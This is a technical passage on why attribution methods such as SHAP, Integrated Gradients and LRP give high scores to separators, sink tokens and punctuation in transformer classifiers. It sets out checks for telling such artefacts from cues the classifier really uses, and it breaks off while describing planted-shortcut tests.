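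The method picks out parts of the network that matter, since removing the two highest-scoring heads in every layer caused an extreme drop in accuracy. But the [SEP] result comes from one head and one pair of sentences. The calculation also scales all the attention weights up from zero without making them sum to one, so in the worked example it would give the sink exactly zero. The finding is good evidence that links to [SEP] can contribute little to a fine-tuned classifier's prediction, but it doesn't predict the score that SHAP or Integrated Gradients would give to the [SEP] token.

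No comparable measurement appears to exist for BOS in decoder classifiers, perhaps partly because researchers often discard the relevant scores, as Admoni and colleagues did with formatting markers. The arithmetic shows that a sink can receive undeserved credit, but how often this happens in practice is unknown.

### The direct route from the readout position

The readout position has an advantage that doesn't depend on sinks. Each layer adds its results to the vector already at a position. Leaving aside the normalization steps, the final vector at the readout position *r* of a 12-layer model is

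$$h_r = x_r + \sum_{l=1}^{12} u_r^{(l)}$$

where $x_r$ is the token's embedding and $u_r^{(l)}$ is what layer *l* adds. If the classification head computes the gap between two logits as $w \cdot h_r$, the gap contains the term $w \cdot x_r$. This is a direct route from the readout token's embedding to the output. Every other token can affect the output only if attention carries its information to position *r*.

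The readout token also has a strong indirect influence, because its vector supplies the queries that determine what the attention heads at this position collect from the rest of the text. In the last layer, only these queries affect the label.

In BERT, [CLS] is the same token at the same position in every review, so $w \cdot x_r$ is a constant. Suppose it is 0.4 in favour of "negative". With an all-zero reference, this route gives [CLS] 0.4 on every review, including the most enthusiastic ones. The score reflects a fixed leaning of the classifier and nothing about the text. (BERT rescales the vector after each addition, so in the real network the term doesn't reach the head unchanged.)

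In a Llama classifier, the readout token of "Great cast, dull film." is the full stop. Ending the review with an exclamation mark instead changes the direct term, because the exclamation mark has a different embedding, and this can shift the logits. A high score for final punctuation may therefore come from its position at the readout, from a real association between punctuation and sentiment, or from both. Only a test of whether the classifier really uses the punctuation can distinguish these explanations.

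### Scores at the embeddings and at hidden layers

Integrated Gradients can also treat the vectors after any layer as its inputs. The scores then refer to positions in the network, even if the software labels them with the original tokens. Suppose that layer 1 copies a signal of 1.2 from "dull" to the [SEP] position, that layer 2 copies it from there to [CLS], and that the classifier uses nothing else. With a reference of zero, the scores are:

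| Vectors scored | "dull" | [SEP] | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

All three rows are correct. The classifier depends on the word "dull", and the signal passes through [SEP] to reach the head. After the final layer, all credit must fall on the readout position, because that position is the head's only input.

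In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied a BERT classifier that judges how two sentences are logically related. Attribution scores at later layers tended to concentrate on [CLS], so they reported scores for the first layer. Using pairs of sentences that differed in only one position, they compared the first-layer score there with the score at a randomly chosen matching position. The differing position scored higher on average, as it should if the scores reflect what decides the label.

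A separator can hold useful information at a hidden layer that doesn't come from the words. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained small models to predict properties of a sentence from the average of BERT's vectors at each layer, leaving out [CLS] and padding, then scored each vector with Gradient × Input. For sentence length, [SEP] and the full stop contributed most in the higher layers. Accuracy in predicting length fell from 0.91 at the first layer to 0.44 at the last, so much of the information had been lost, but these final tokens retained some of it.

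Mohebbi and colleagues found that a small model could read the length of a text from the [SEP] representation in pre-trained BERT. This is compatible with Clark and colleagues' finding that [SEP] attends mostly to separators, because the position of the last [SEP] already gives the length, without any information from the words. The result doesn't show that a fine-tuned classifier uses the length.

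A hidden-layer score doesn't show what information a vector contains. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One internal unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Integrated Gradients gives each unit a score of 7, although they depend on different inputs. Similarly, a high score for the vector at [SEP] could come from the word "dull" or from the separator's own position.

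*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimates how much each input token contributed to a hidden vector. It calculates the gradient of the vector with respect to each token's embedding, then divides the gradient's length by the sum of these lengths over all tokens. The resulting shares measure only sensitivity to small changes, so they can miss an input whose effect has levelled off. For a heatmap of a review's own words and punctuation, it is simpler to calculate attribution scores at the embeddings, before attention has moved any information between positions.

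## How layer normalization can turn gradient scores into noise

Layer normalization, a step that transformers apply to every token's vector, can distort gradient scores whatever the token is. It shifts and rescales the vector so that its numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1, which helps to keep training stable. For a vector $x$ with mean μ and variance Var,

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}}}$$

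The small constant ε, which is 10<sup>−12</sup> in BERT, prevents division by zero. The network then applies a learned scale and shift, which don't affect the argument below.

*Layer Normalization* (2016) points out that rescaling an input leaves its normalized form unchanged. The vector (1, 2, 6) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so its normalized form is (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The vector (2, 4, 12) has the same normalized form.

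### Why the products cancel

A token's Gradient × Input score measures how fast the output changes as the token's whole vector is scaled. If layer normalization comes next, scaling the vector has almost no effect, so the score is almost zero. This means the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the vector.

To get the exact size of the effect, multiply the vector by a factor *t*. Its normalized form becomes

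$$y(t) = \frac{t\,(x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + t^2\,\mathrm{Var}}}$$

Differentiating at *t* = 1 and applying the chain rule gives the result of Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}}\right) \sum_i y_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}$$

With a variance of 0.0025 and BERT's ε, the factor in brackets is 4 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Neural networks usually run with about seven significant digits or fewer, so the remaining score is smaller than the rounding error. Ali and colleagues call this a relevance collapse. They write the mean and variance as averages over the tokens of a text, but BERT normalizes each token's vector separately, so the same algebra makes every token's score collapse, not only the total for the text.

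Suppose the output is the third normalized number in the example, 1.39. The products of gradient and input for (1, 2, 6) are 0.044, −0.110 and 0.066, which add up to zero. The gradient itself isn't zero, so a score based only on the gradient's length can still pick out tokens that the output is sensitive to.

Averaging the gradient's numbers, as some studies do, doesn't work. Layer normalization subtracts the mean, so adding the same amount to every number in a vector changes nothing, and the gradient's numbers must average to zero. Results from Bastings and colleagues show signs of this. For any one text, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times a positive constant, so both should rank the tokens identically. On BERT, however, the mean gradient found planted tokens at slightly different rates for logits and probabilities in six of nine tests, which rounding error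 would explain.

### The zero reference in BERT

BERT normalizes the sum of the token, position and segment vectors before its first layer. If the reference sets this whole sum to zero, the straight path from the reference to the input only rescales each vector. Normalization removes that scaling, so every point on the path after zero has the same normalized vectors and output, apart from the effect of ε, the small constant in the normalization formula.

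The gradient does change in size. At fraction α of the path it is 1/α times the gradient at the text, because a given change matters more to a shorter vector. With *m* evenly spaced steps, Integrated Gradients gives

$$\hat\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{m}{k}\,\nabla_{x_i}F(x) = \left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m\right) x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}F(x)$$

This is Gradient × Input times a constant. The constant is 5.2 for 100 steps and 7.5 for 1,000, so the extra 900 steps multiply every score by 1.44 and leave the ranking unchanged. Gradient × Input is almost zero here, so the total is too, and the completeness check fails by nearly the whole difference between the two outputs. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that for any fixed number of steps, the zero-reference score across a layer normalization approaches zero as ε does.

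The completeness theorem still holds when ε is above zero, because the exact integral has the right total, but nearly all of the change occurs close to the reference. With a variance of 0.0025, the normalized vector reaches 99.5% of its full size by α = 0.0002, before the first of 1,000 evenly spaced points at α = 0.001. Capturing the change would take hundreds of thousands of steps. A reference that points in a different direction from the text's vectors, such as a row of [MASK] embeddings, avoids this particular problem.

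### Does this explain the published results?

Bastings and colleagues found that Gradient × Input and zero-reference Integrated Gradients located planted tokens in BERT equally often in all nine of their tests, to two decimal places. They reported this similarity but didn't explain it. Layer normalization is a likely cause, but this is an inference that depends on which embedding they differentiated with respect to. They call it the embedding vector of the input token and don't say whether it includes the position vector.

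If it was the whole sum, the output stays constant along the path, so neither the number of steps nor the choice between logits and probabilities can affect the ranking. The results match both predictions. With a [MASK] reference, by contrast, the choice between logits and probabilities made a clear difference. The two methods also gave different results on an LSTM, an older type of network, whose description mentions no layer normalization.

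If they differentiated only the token part *e* of the sum and left the position and segment parts *p* in place, the path changes the vector's direction, and the two methods should generally differ. Gradient × Input would also have an odd property. The gradient *g* is perpendicular to the sum *e* + *p*, so

$$g \cdot e = -\,g \cdot p$$

A word's score would be equal in size and opposite in sign to the combined score for its position and segment. For example, if position 200 and its segment together scored 0.2 towards the negative label, the word there would score −0.2.

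The whole-sum reading fits the agreement between the methods better. But if it is correct, the scores should be little more than rounding error and should vary between logits and probabilities, as the mean gradient did. The paper gives a single set of Gradient × Input results for both, and the method found the planted tokens far more often than chance, so some systematic signal seems to have survived. Measuring the completeness gap on the same models would help settle whether the whole-sum reading is correct, since it predicts a gap of almost 100%.

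### Why decoders behave differently

Llama and similar decoders normalize inside each block. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes, this design places the normalization before the attention computation. The block normalizes a copy of the vector, computes an update *u* from the copy, and adds *u* to the original vector. If the path multiplies the embedding by α, the first block's update stays the same but the result is

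$$\alpha x + u$$

At α = 0.1, the embedding has a tenth of its usual size relative to the update. The output therefore changes along the path, and Integrated Gradients is no longer a multiple of Gradient × Input.

Two parts of the problem remain. The first block's normalized input jumps to nearly full strength as soon as α rises above zero, and evenly spaced steps can miss its effect. Llama also normalizes the final vector before the classification head. If Gradient × Input scores the parts of that vector (the readout token's embedding and each layer's update), the scores must add up to almost zero, however confident the prediction is.

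Tests on image transformers of this design give some idea of the practical difference. Mehri and colleagues covered the highest-scoring parts of images and measured how fast accuracy fell. Averaged over four datasets, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps scored 36.6 and Gradient × Input scored 37.0, compared with 26.9 for a random order. The two methods' scores on individual datasets were close but not identical.

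### The second break, in attention heads

Gradient × Input also gives wrong totals for attention heads, because a token affects a head's output through both its value and the attention weights. Suppose a head gives "dull" a weight of 0.8 and a value of 2, and a comma a weight of 0.2 and a value of 0, so the output is 1.6. Scaling up all the input vectors slightly raises both the value of "dull" and its weight, because the queries and keys grow too. The Gradient × Input scores therefore sum to 2.49 instead of 1.6, and the extra 0.89 comes from the change in weights.

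In general, Ali and colleagues show that the excess is twice the covariance between the attention scores (before the softmax) and the vectors being averaged, multiplied by the gradient of the output. It can be positive or negative, so some heads get too much influence on the heatmap and others too little. Integrated Gradients with enough steps avoids this problem because it accounts for changes in the attention weights along the path.

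### Freezing the weights and the scale

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, avoids relying on the gradient of the whole network. It starts with the logit and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they get relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The relevance in each layer adds up to the logit itself, except for any share that goes to the network's constant terms, so the user doesn't have to choose a reference input.

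The rule works for weighted sums, but attention and normalization aren't weighted sums. Ali and colleagues make them behave like weighted sums by treating the attention weights and the normalization factor as constants during the backward pass. This doesn't change the classifier's output. They then run ordinary Gradient × Input, which takes a single backward pass. In the vector example, freezing the divisor at 2.16 gives products of −0.15, −0.31 and 1.85, which add up to the output, 1.39. In the attention example, freezing the weight at 0.8 gives "dull" a score of 1.6.

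To test the scores, they started from texts of "unknown" tokens and restored the original tokens in order of score, highest first. The measure is the average probability of the correct label along the way (higher is better):

| Order of restoring tokens | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.911 |
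| Normalization factor frozen | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Most of the gain comes from freezing the normalization factor, which supports the view that normalization does more of the damage. Plain Gradient × Input still does much better than a random order, so its scores were not pure noise in these models. The study didn't include Integrated Gradients, and its texts of mostly unknown tokens are off-distribution.

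The gains also depend on the implementation and the kind of model. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early code for this method applied LRP rules only to attention, not to the activation functions of the feed-forward networks. In Mehri and colleagues' image tests, the method averaged 33.9, below the 37.0 of plain Gradient × Input.

Freezing attention amounts to assuming that a token matters only through the content it passes on, so a word that merely redirects attention to other words gets no credit for doing so.

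### Giving credit to attention weights

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, reject that assumption. Where a head multiplies an attention weight by a value, their method gives half of the relevance to each. It passes the weight's half back through the softmax with a linear approximation:

$$R_i = z_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j}\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the attention score before the softmax, $a_i$ is the resulting weight, and $R_{a_i}$ is the relevance of that weight. A softmax gives equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues assign part of the relevance to a constant term that belongs to no token. The token scores then need not add up to the logit.

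The earlier example of an attention sink, with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, shows how much these choices matter for special tokens. The table adds scores from the two LRP methods to the earlier SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores. The AttnLRP scores assume attention scores of 2.2 for the sink and 0 for the words.

| Method | Sink | Words | Readout token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
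| Integrated Gradients | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Frozen attention | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Freezing the attention weights removes the sink's credit. AttnLRP restores some of it and also assigns relevance to the readout token, whose query directed attention to the sink. The remaining 0.45 goes to the constant term. A separator can therefore be blank on one heatmap and coloured on another, even though both heatmaps come from forms of LRP.

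*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that the equal split also breaks implementation invariance, so the same function can get different scores depending on how the network computes it. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets half of the relevance, and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6.

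They also compared the two methods on BERT classifiers for film reviews, using the effect of removing one token at a time as the standard. Frozen attention matched this standard more closely, mainly because of the middle and later layers, but AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete many tokens. We can't tell from these results which method is more faithful, since removing single tokens gives redundant words almost no credit. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to study failures of large language models, citing its faithfulness, even though it doesn't fully conserve relevance.

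### Scoring positions as well as tokens

These methods score a token's embedding but leave out the contribution of its position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) includes it. In models such as BERT, the method splits the relevance of each summed embedding between its token and position vectors in proportion to their values. In Llama, it collects relevance for the rotations of the queries and keys at each layer. This could matter for a final [SEP], whose position indicates the length of the text.

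On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the method reduced the error from AttnLRP's 7.63 to 6.52, or by 14.5%, in a test that restores tokens in order of score. On the smaller TinyLlama, the full method reduced the error from 8.07 to 4.92, or by 39%. The 51% improvement that Bakish and colleagues report for TinyLlama is for a variant that scores only positions. When they removed tokens instead, the full method's error on TinyLlama was slightly higher than AttnLRP's, at 4.08 compared with 4.03.

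The method discards negative contributions before adding up each token's score, because Bakish and colleagues wanted to keep negative values in the last layers from cancelling relevance found earlier. As a result, the final scores don't add up to the logit, and "great" in "Great cast, dull film." could never appear as evidence against the negative label.

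## How to tell an artefact from a token the classifier really uses

A high score on a separator, comma or line break can have several causes:

- The calculation is inaccurate, for example because it used too few steps or coalitions.
- The reference input lacks the token, so the score measures a contrast that never occurs in real texts.
- The network needs the token in order to work normally, as with an attention sink, but the token doesn't favour either label.
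- The token is a real cue. Its presence, number or position differs between the classes, perhaps because their texts differ in length, formatting or source.

Calculation errors and unsuitable reference inputs produce artefacts. An attention sink's score can be accurate, but reading that score as evidence for the label is still a mistake.

Unexpected tokens can also receive high relevance when a class is marked by a missing word. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned RoBERTa 200 times on ten-word sentences, changing only the random seed. When one class always contained "John" and the other "James", LRP gave high relevance only to the name. They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. In those sentences, average relevance was highest at the beginning, at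 the end and around the replaced word. Integrated Gradients and SHAP might behave differently, because a masked reference also lacks "John" and may already get the same label, leaving little difference in output to distribute among the tokens.

### Why a token in every text can matter

[SEP] appears in every text, so its presence can't separate the classes, but its effect can vary from text to text. A simple example is fastText, a classifier that averages the vectors of a text's words. According to *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), fastText adds the same end marker to every document and learns a weight for it. Suppose the marker contributes 2 to a label's score before averaging. In a text of four words it is one of five tokens and adds 0.4, while in a text of 99 words it adds 0.02. The marker therefore pushes short texts towards the label more than long ones. The researchers removed this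 bias by setting the marker's weight to zero.

BERT classifiers could also use text length, through the position of [SEP]. *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* (2022) describes length as a shortcut for transformer classifiers. The researchers encountered the problem in their own work on claim files, where basic and catastrophic claims differ in length.

A token can also matter because the network stores information from other words at its position. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction in a decoder's vectors that tracks sentiment. Removing this direction at every position reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on film-review sentences by 76%. Removing it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%, so the commas held sentiment collected from the words before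 them. This model classified the sentences from a prompt, without fine-tuning.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested three fine-tuned decoders that answer logic questions with "true", "false" or "unknown". They set the vectors at chosen positions to zero, one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, accuracy stayed high when they kept only the vectors at the full stops and question mark, and zeroing only those vectors ruined it. The same was true of one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. The prompts ended with the question mark, and the answer was probably read from that position, so part of the GPT-2 result may have little to do with punctuation.

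Even the first few positions can hold information that fine-tuning put there. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran unrelated web text through 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects and through the same models before fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two versions' vectors at each of the first five positions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they translated this difference into words and got "Culinary". Removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, so the models were using it. Adding one unrelated text to the training data for every ten fine-tuning texts made the difference considerably weaker.

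These models generate text, but a film-review classifier's training texts also share a subject. If the same thing happens in the classifier, a BOS token's attribution could reflect a real effect of fine-tuning that is the same for every review and doesn't distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

### Three published cases

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text*, fine-tuned the language model T5 to identify whether a person or one of four language models wrote a text. They then removed punctuation from the test texts. The table gives the F1 score of their classifier, T5-Sentinel, for recognising each source:

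| Source | Original text | No full stops | No commas | No punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.886 | 0.661 | 0.784 | 0.493 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.949 | 0.645 | 0.861 | 0.096 |
| PaLM | 0.901 | 0.619 | 0.794 | 0.120 |
| LLaMA | 0.969 | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.880 |
| GPT-2 | 0.955 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.729 |

Removing any other single punctuation mark made little difference. Chen and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients with a [PAD] baseline and found high scores on clauses and repeated verbs as well as punctuation. They concluded that T5-Sentinel hadn't overfitted to punctuation but had learned the structure of the text, which removing punctuation disrupts.

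That may be right, especially as most marks were about equally common in all the sources. But words can get high scores even when the classifier depends heavily on full stops, and Chen and colleagues printed only five heatmaps. The deletion test doesn't resolve this either. T5-Sentinel had never been trained on long texts without full stops, so it could fail on them whether it had learned sentence structure or something cruder. Moving the full stops while keeping their number the same would be more informative.

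In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2025), Miok, Klemen and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict from discharge summaries whether patients with kidney stones had stayed in hospital longer than the median. They explained 20 predictions with LIME, which masks random sets of words and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs. The tokens that appeared most often among the top ten for each prediction included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". Miok and colleagues attribute this to the tokens' frequency or placement rather than their meaning. Counting how often a token appears in these lists favours common words, because a rarer word such as "ureteral" can appear only in the lists for summaries that contain it.

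The underscores may, however, carry information about length of stay. The summaries come from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database, and *CURA* (2026) explains that its underscores replace information that could identify a patient. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) examined 100 placeholders whose type its rules couldn't determine, and all stood for names. A longer stay could involve more doctors and more dates, and so more underscores. Miok and colleagues didn't test this, but an easy first test would be to compare the number of placeholders in long and short stays.

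Miok and colleagues' deletion test suggests that the tokens LIME ranked highest mattered to the classifier. Removing the top one or two lowered the predicted probability sharply, while removing random tokens had a weaker effect. However, when LIME masked random words in an invented note, the classifier still gave 86 of the 500 versions a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that were close to nonsense. Miok and colleagues see this as a flaw in masking methods, but it would also happen if the classifier used only a few of the words.

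*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) provides evidence that Integrated Gradients doesn't always highlight uninformative tokens. It compares explanations of a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on film-review sentences. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to trace attention from [CLS] back to the input, often highlighted [CLS], punctuation and function words. Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". SHAP also found sentiment words, but its scores were noisy and varied between runs. The comparison is qualitative, and Kancharla judged faithfulness partly by whether the highlighted tokens could plausibly influence the prediction, which favours sensible-looking heatmaps.

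### Recalculate the scores first

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, and the first is to list the tokens the classifier receives. Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) that RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks while DeBERTa-v3's discards them. A DeBERTa-v3 classifier therefore can't use line breaks. T5-Sentinel's tokenizer may also discard them, which would explain why merging repeated line breaks left all its scores unchanged to three decimal places.

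The next things to check are the completeness gap and the attention mask. If the gap is large, or if the highlight disappears when the number of steps doubles, the cause is numerical error. The equivalent check for SHAP is to repeat the calculation with new samples or a higher limit on model runs. If adding padding changes the output, the user should fix the mask or the readout position before interpreting any scores.

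The user can then recompute the scores with the special tokens kept in the reference. [SEP] will score zero by construction, so the user should compare the other tokens' scores with their earlier values. If those scores barely change, the separator's credit was largely separate from theirs, whereas a large change means that the effect of the words depends on having a separator. In either case, the classifier may still use the position of [SEP]. Punctuation should stay among the scored tokens. Admoni and colleagues say in an appendix that their main experiments held chat-template markers fixed but still scored punctuation, because it may reflect what the model has learned.

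For a comma or full stop, the next step is to change the reference, for example from [MASK] to the average embedding. A highlight that appears with only one reference is probably an artefact of that reference. If it appears with several, the classifier is more likely to be using the token, although the usual references are all unnatural inputs and could produce the same artefact.

### Edit real texts

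The most useful check is to replace or move the token in ordinary texts of both classes and run the classifier again. This avoids masks and blended embeddings, and it can distinguish a token that favours one class from one that must be present for the network to work properly but favours neither.

Suppose the negative logit minus the positive logit is 2 on a negative review and −2 on a positive one. If removing the full stop changes these differences to 1 and −3, the full stop was evidence for the negative label in both reviews. If it changes them to 1 and −1, the full stop strengthened whichever label the other words supported. If neither difference changes, the classifier doesn't depend on that full stop in these texts, though another token may carry the same information.

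Testing a token by editing the text requires a control edit, because removing punctuation can hurt a model's performance generally. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowered language models' performance. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used a control edit when they studied detectors of machine-written text on scientific abstracts. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine-written ones were mostly single blocks. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the line lengths, spacing and punctuation style of human ones, without changing any words. As the control, they applied the formatting typical of machine texts to the same abstracts.

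With one public detector, the human formatting reversed 42–58% of the correct decisions on machine-written scientific abstracts from arXiv, after subtracting the placebo's effect. The detector had correctly identified fewer than half of these abstracts to begin with. On a dataset where line breaks were more common in machine texts, the effect changed direction, as it should if the detector responds to line breaks and not to editing in general. Giving human texts the machine formatting reversed at most 2% of correct decisions, so the detector treated line breaks as a sign of a human writer but didn't treat their absence as a sign of a machine.

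Letting a language model choose the replacement can make a word the classifier relies on seem unimportant, because the model may put the same word back. *Double Trouble* (2021) found that BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49–65% of the time on three datasets. A final full stop is especially easy to guess.

### Compare with an untrained head and other seeds

Randomization checks compare a method's scores for the classifier with its scores for a model that hasn't learned the task. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions: replacing the model's weights with random ones, and training the model on shuffled labels. The scores should change in both. Passing is necessary, but a method can pass and still be uninformative.

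*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) reports such a check on 16 combinations of model and dataset. They took the top quarter of tokens from two models and divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 14% on this measure.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and random head |
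|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

With Integrated Gradients, a trained classifier's top tokens overlapped almost as much with a random head's as with a second trained classifier's.

Some of this may come from their use of the unsigned L2 norm to calculate the scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) cites evidence that Integrated Gradients passes a similar check when the scores keep their signs. But *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found a correlation of about 0.5 on a table of wine measurements even after randomizing the entire network, while methods that remove features passed. One likely reason is that the factor $x_i - r_i$ in Integrated Gradients doesn't depend on the network's weights.

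Zafar and colleagues also randomized only the head and left the fine-tuned encoder (the network below the head) intact. Fine-tuning has already made the encoder respond strongly to words like "dull", and a random head can pick up that response. A stricter test puts the random head on the encoder as it was before fine-tuning. If the full stop is still highlighted, fine-tuning isn't needed to explain the highlight. If the highlight appears only after fine-tuning, the classifier probably learned something involving the full stop.

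Retraining the classifier with other seeds shows whether the data consistently produces the highlight. The two trained models in the table agreed on the vast majority of predictions, yet their top tokens often differed. Wu and Ong found that a new initialization changed BERT's relevance scores only to a limited extent, though more for longer sentences. A highlight that appears with only one seed isn't necessarily wrong, because two classifiers can reach the same labels using different tokens. Repeating the text edits on each model shows whether the models rely on different tokens.

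### Retrain without the cue

The last check is to count how often the token occurs under each label, then remove or balance it in the training data and train again. (Researchers can also insert a cue on purpose, so that they know the right explanation in advance.)

Voznyuk and Grabovoy's RoBERTa detectors, trained on the arXiv abstracts, reached F1 scores of at least 0.995 on abstracts from the same source. On four datasets without the formatting difference, they scored 0.333, the score a detector gets by giving every text the same label. Standardizing the formatting before training raised the average score on these datasets to 0.652. The original detectors had relied on formatting instead of signals that also work on other datasets.

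If a classifier retrained without a token does just as well, that doesn't prove the original ignored the token. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular fake-news dataset in which 99.2% of the real articles name the Reuters agency, compared with 0.04% of the fake ones. Removing the name and retraining a simple word-based classifier lowered its F1 score only from 0.9935 to 0.9886. Other signs of the source remained, such as "said" and weekday names in real articles and "featured image" in fake ones. On fact-checked political statements from another dataset, classifiers trained on the cleaned articles were little better than chance at ranking true statements above false ones. The retraining check should therefore include a test on texts from a new source.

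### A full stop and a separator, worked through

In the invented heatmap for "Great cast, dull film.", [SEP] scored 0.6 and the full stop 0.2 towards the negative label. Suppose the checks give these results, which are also invented:

| Check | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Double the steps, add padding | The scores and the output stay the same | Numerical error and a faulty mask are unlikely |
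| Keep [CLS] and [SEP] in the reference | [SEP] drops to 0, "dull" rises to 1.0 and the full stop to 0.6 | The word scores depended on whether the reference had a separator |
| Replace [MASK] with the average embedding | The full stop scores 0.5 | Its credit doesn't come from one particular reference |
| Remove the final full stop from 200 reviews | The negative logit falls by about 0.5 in both classes; removing a comma changes it by 0.05 | The full stop is evidence for the negative label |
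| Use a random head on the original BERT, then four new seeds | The highlight disappears with the random head and returns with every seed | Fine-tuning on this data reliably produces it |
| Balance final full stops across the labels and retrain | Removing one now changes the logit by 0.03 | The imbalance in the training data was the cause |

The original classifier really used the full stop, so a moderator or auditor should know about it. The separator's score of 0.6 depended on a reference without a separator, but the classifier could still be using the length of the review. To find out, the user would have to add neutral sentences to reviews of both kinds and see whether the logits shift towards one label.

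## Tests on classifiers with planted shortcuts

Checking whether a classifier uses one suspicious full stop takes several experiments, and the result doesn't apply to other heatmaps. Researchers judge how far to trust an attribution method in general by testing it on classifiers whose real cues they already know.

When attribution methods disagree, testing them on an ordinary classifier doesn't show which is right. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, the token "eastwood" in a film-review sentence gets the highest score in the sentence by gradient length, the lowest under Gradient × Input and LIME, and a middling one under Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with a label can't tell from these scores whether it does.

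### Building a classifier with a known answer

Bastings and colleagues start with three datasets: film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They make each dataset 20% larger by adding synthetic examples. To create one, they pick a text at random, insert artificial tokens at random positions and set the label according to those tokens, whatever the text says. There are three types of shortcut:

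- **Single token:** the text contains either #0 or #1, which gives the label.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 gives the label, but only if another artificial token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The artificial tokens are new entries in the vocabulary, so no original text contains them. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also put one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so that the classifier learns to ignore a token that appears without the other. Real cues can also depend on a combination of tokens. For example, the "3" in "3 out of 10" doesn't make a review negative by itself.

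The BERT classifiers trained on the mixed data use the shortcuts. They were at least 99.7% accurate on test sets where every text contains a shortcut. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50% on these sets, which is chance level, so the rest of the text didn't help. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the classifiers had also learned the ordinary task.

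These checks prove that the planted tokens decide the label, but not that the other tokens have no effect. "Dull" may still lower the positive logit of a text that #1 marks as positive without changing the label. The test therefore measures only whether the planted tokens rank first.

### Precision at k and mean rank

Let $S(x)$ be the planted tokens in text *x*, and *k* their number, which is 1 or 2. Precision at *k* is the share of the *k* highest-scoring tokens that are planted ones, averaged over the test set *D*:

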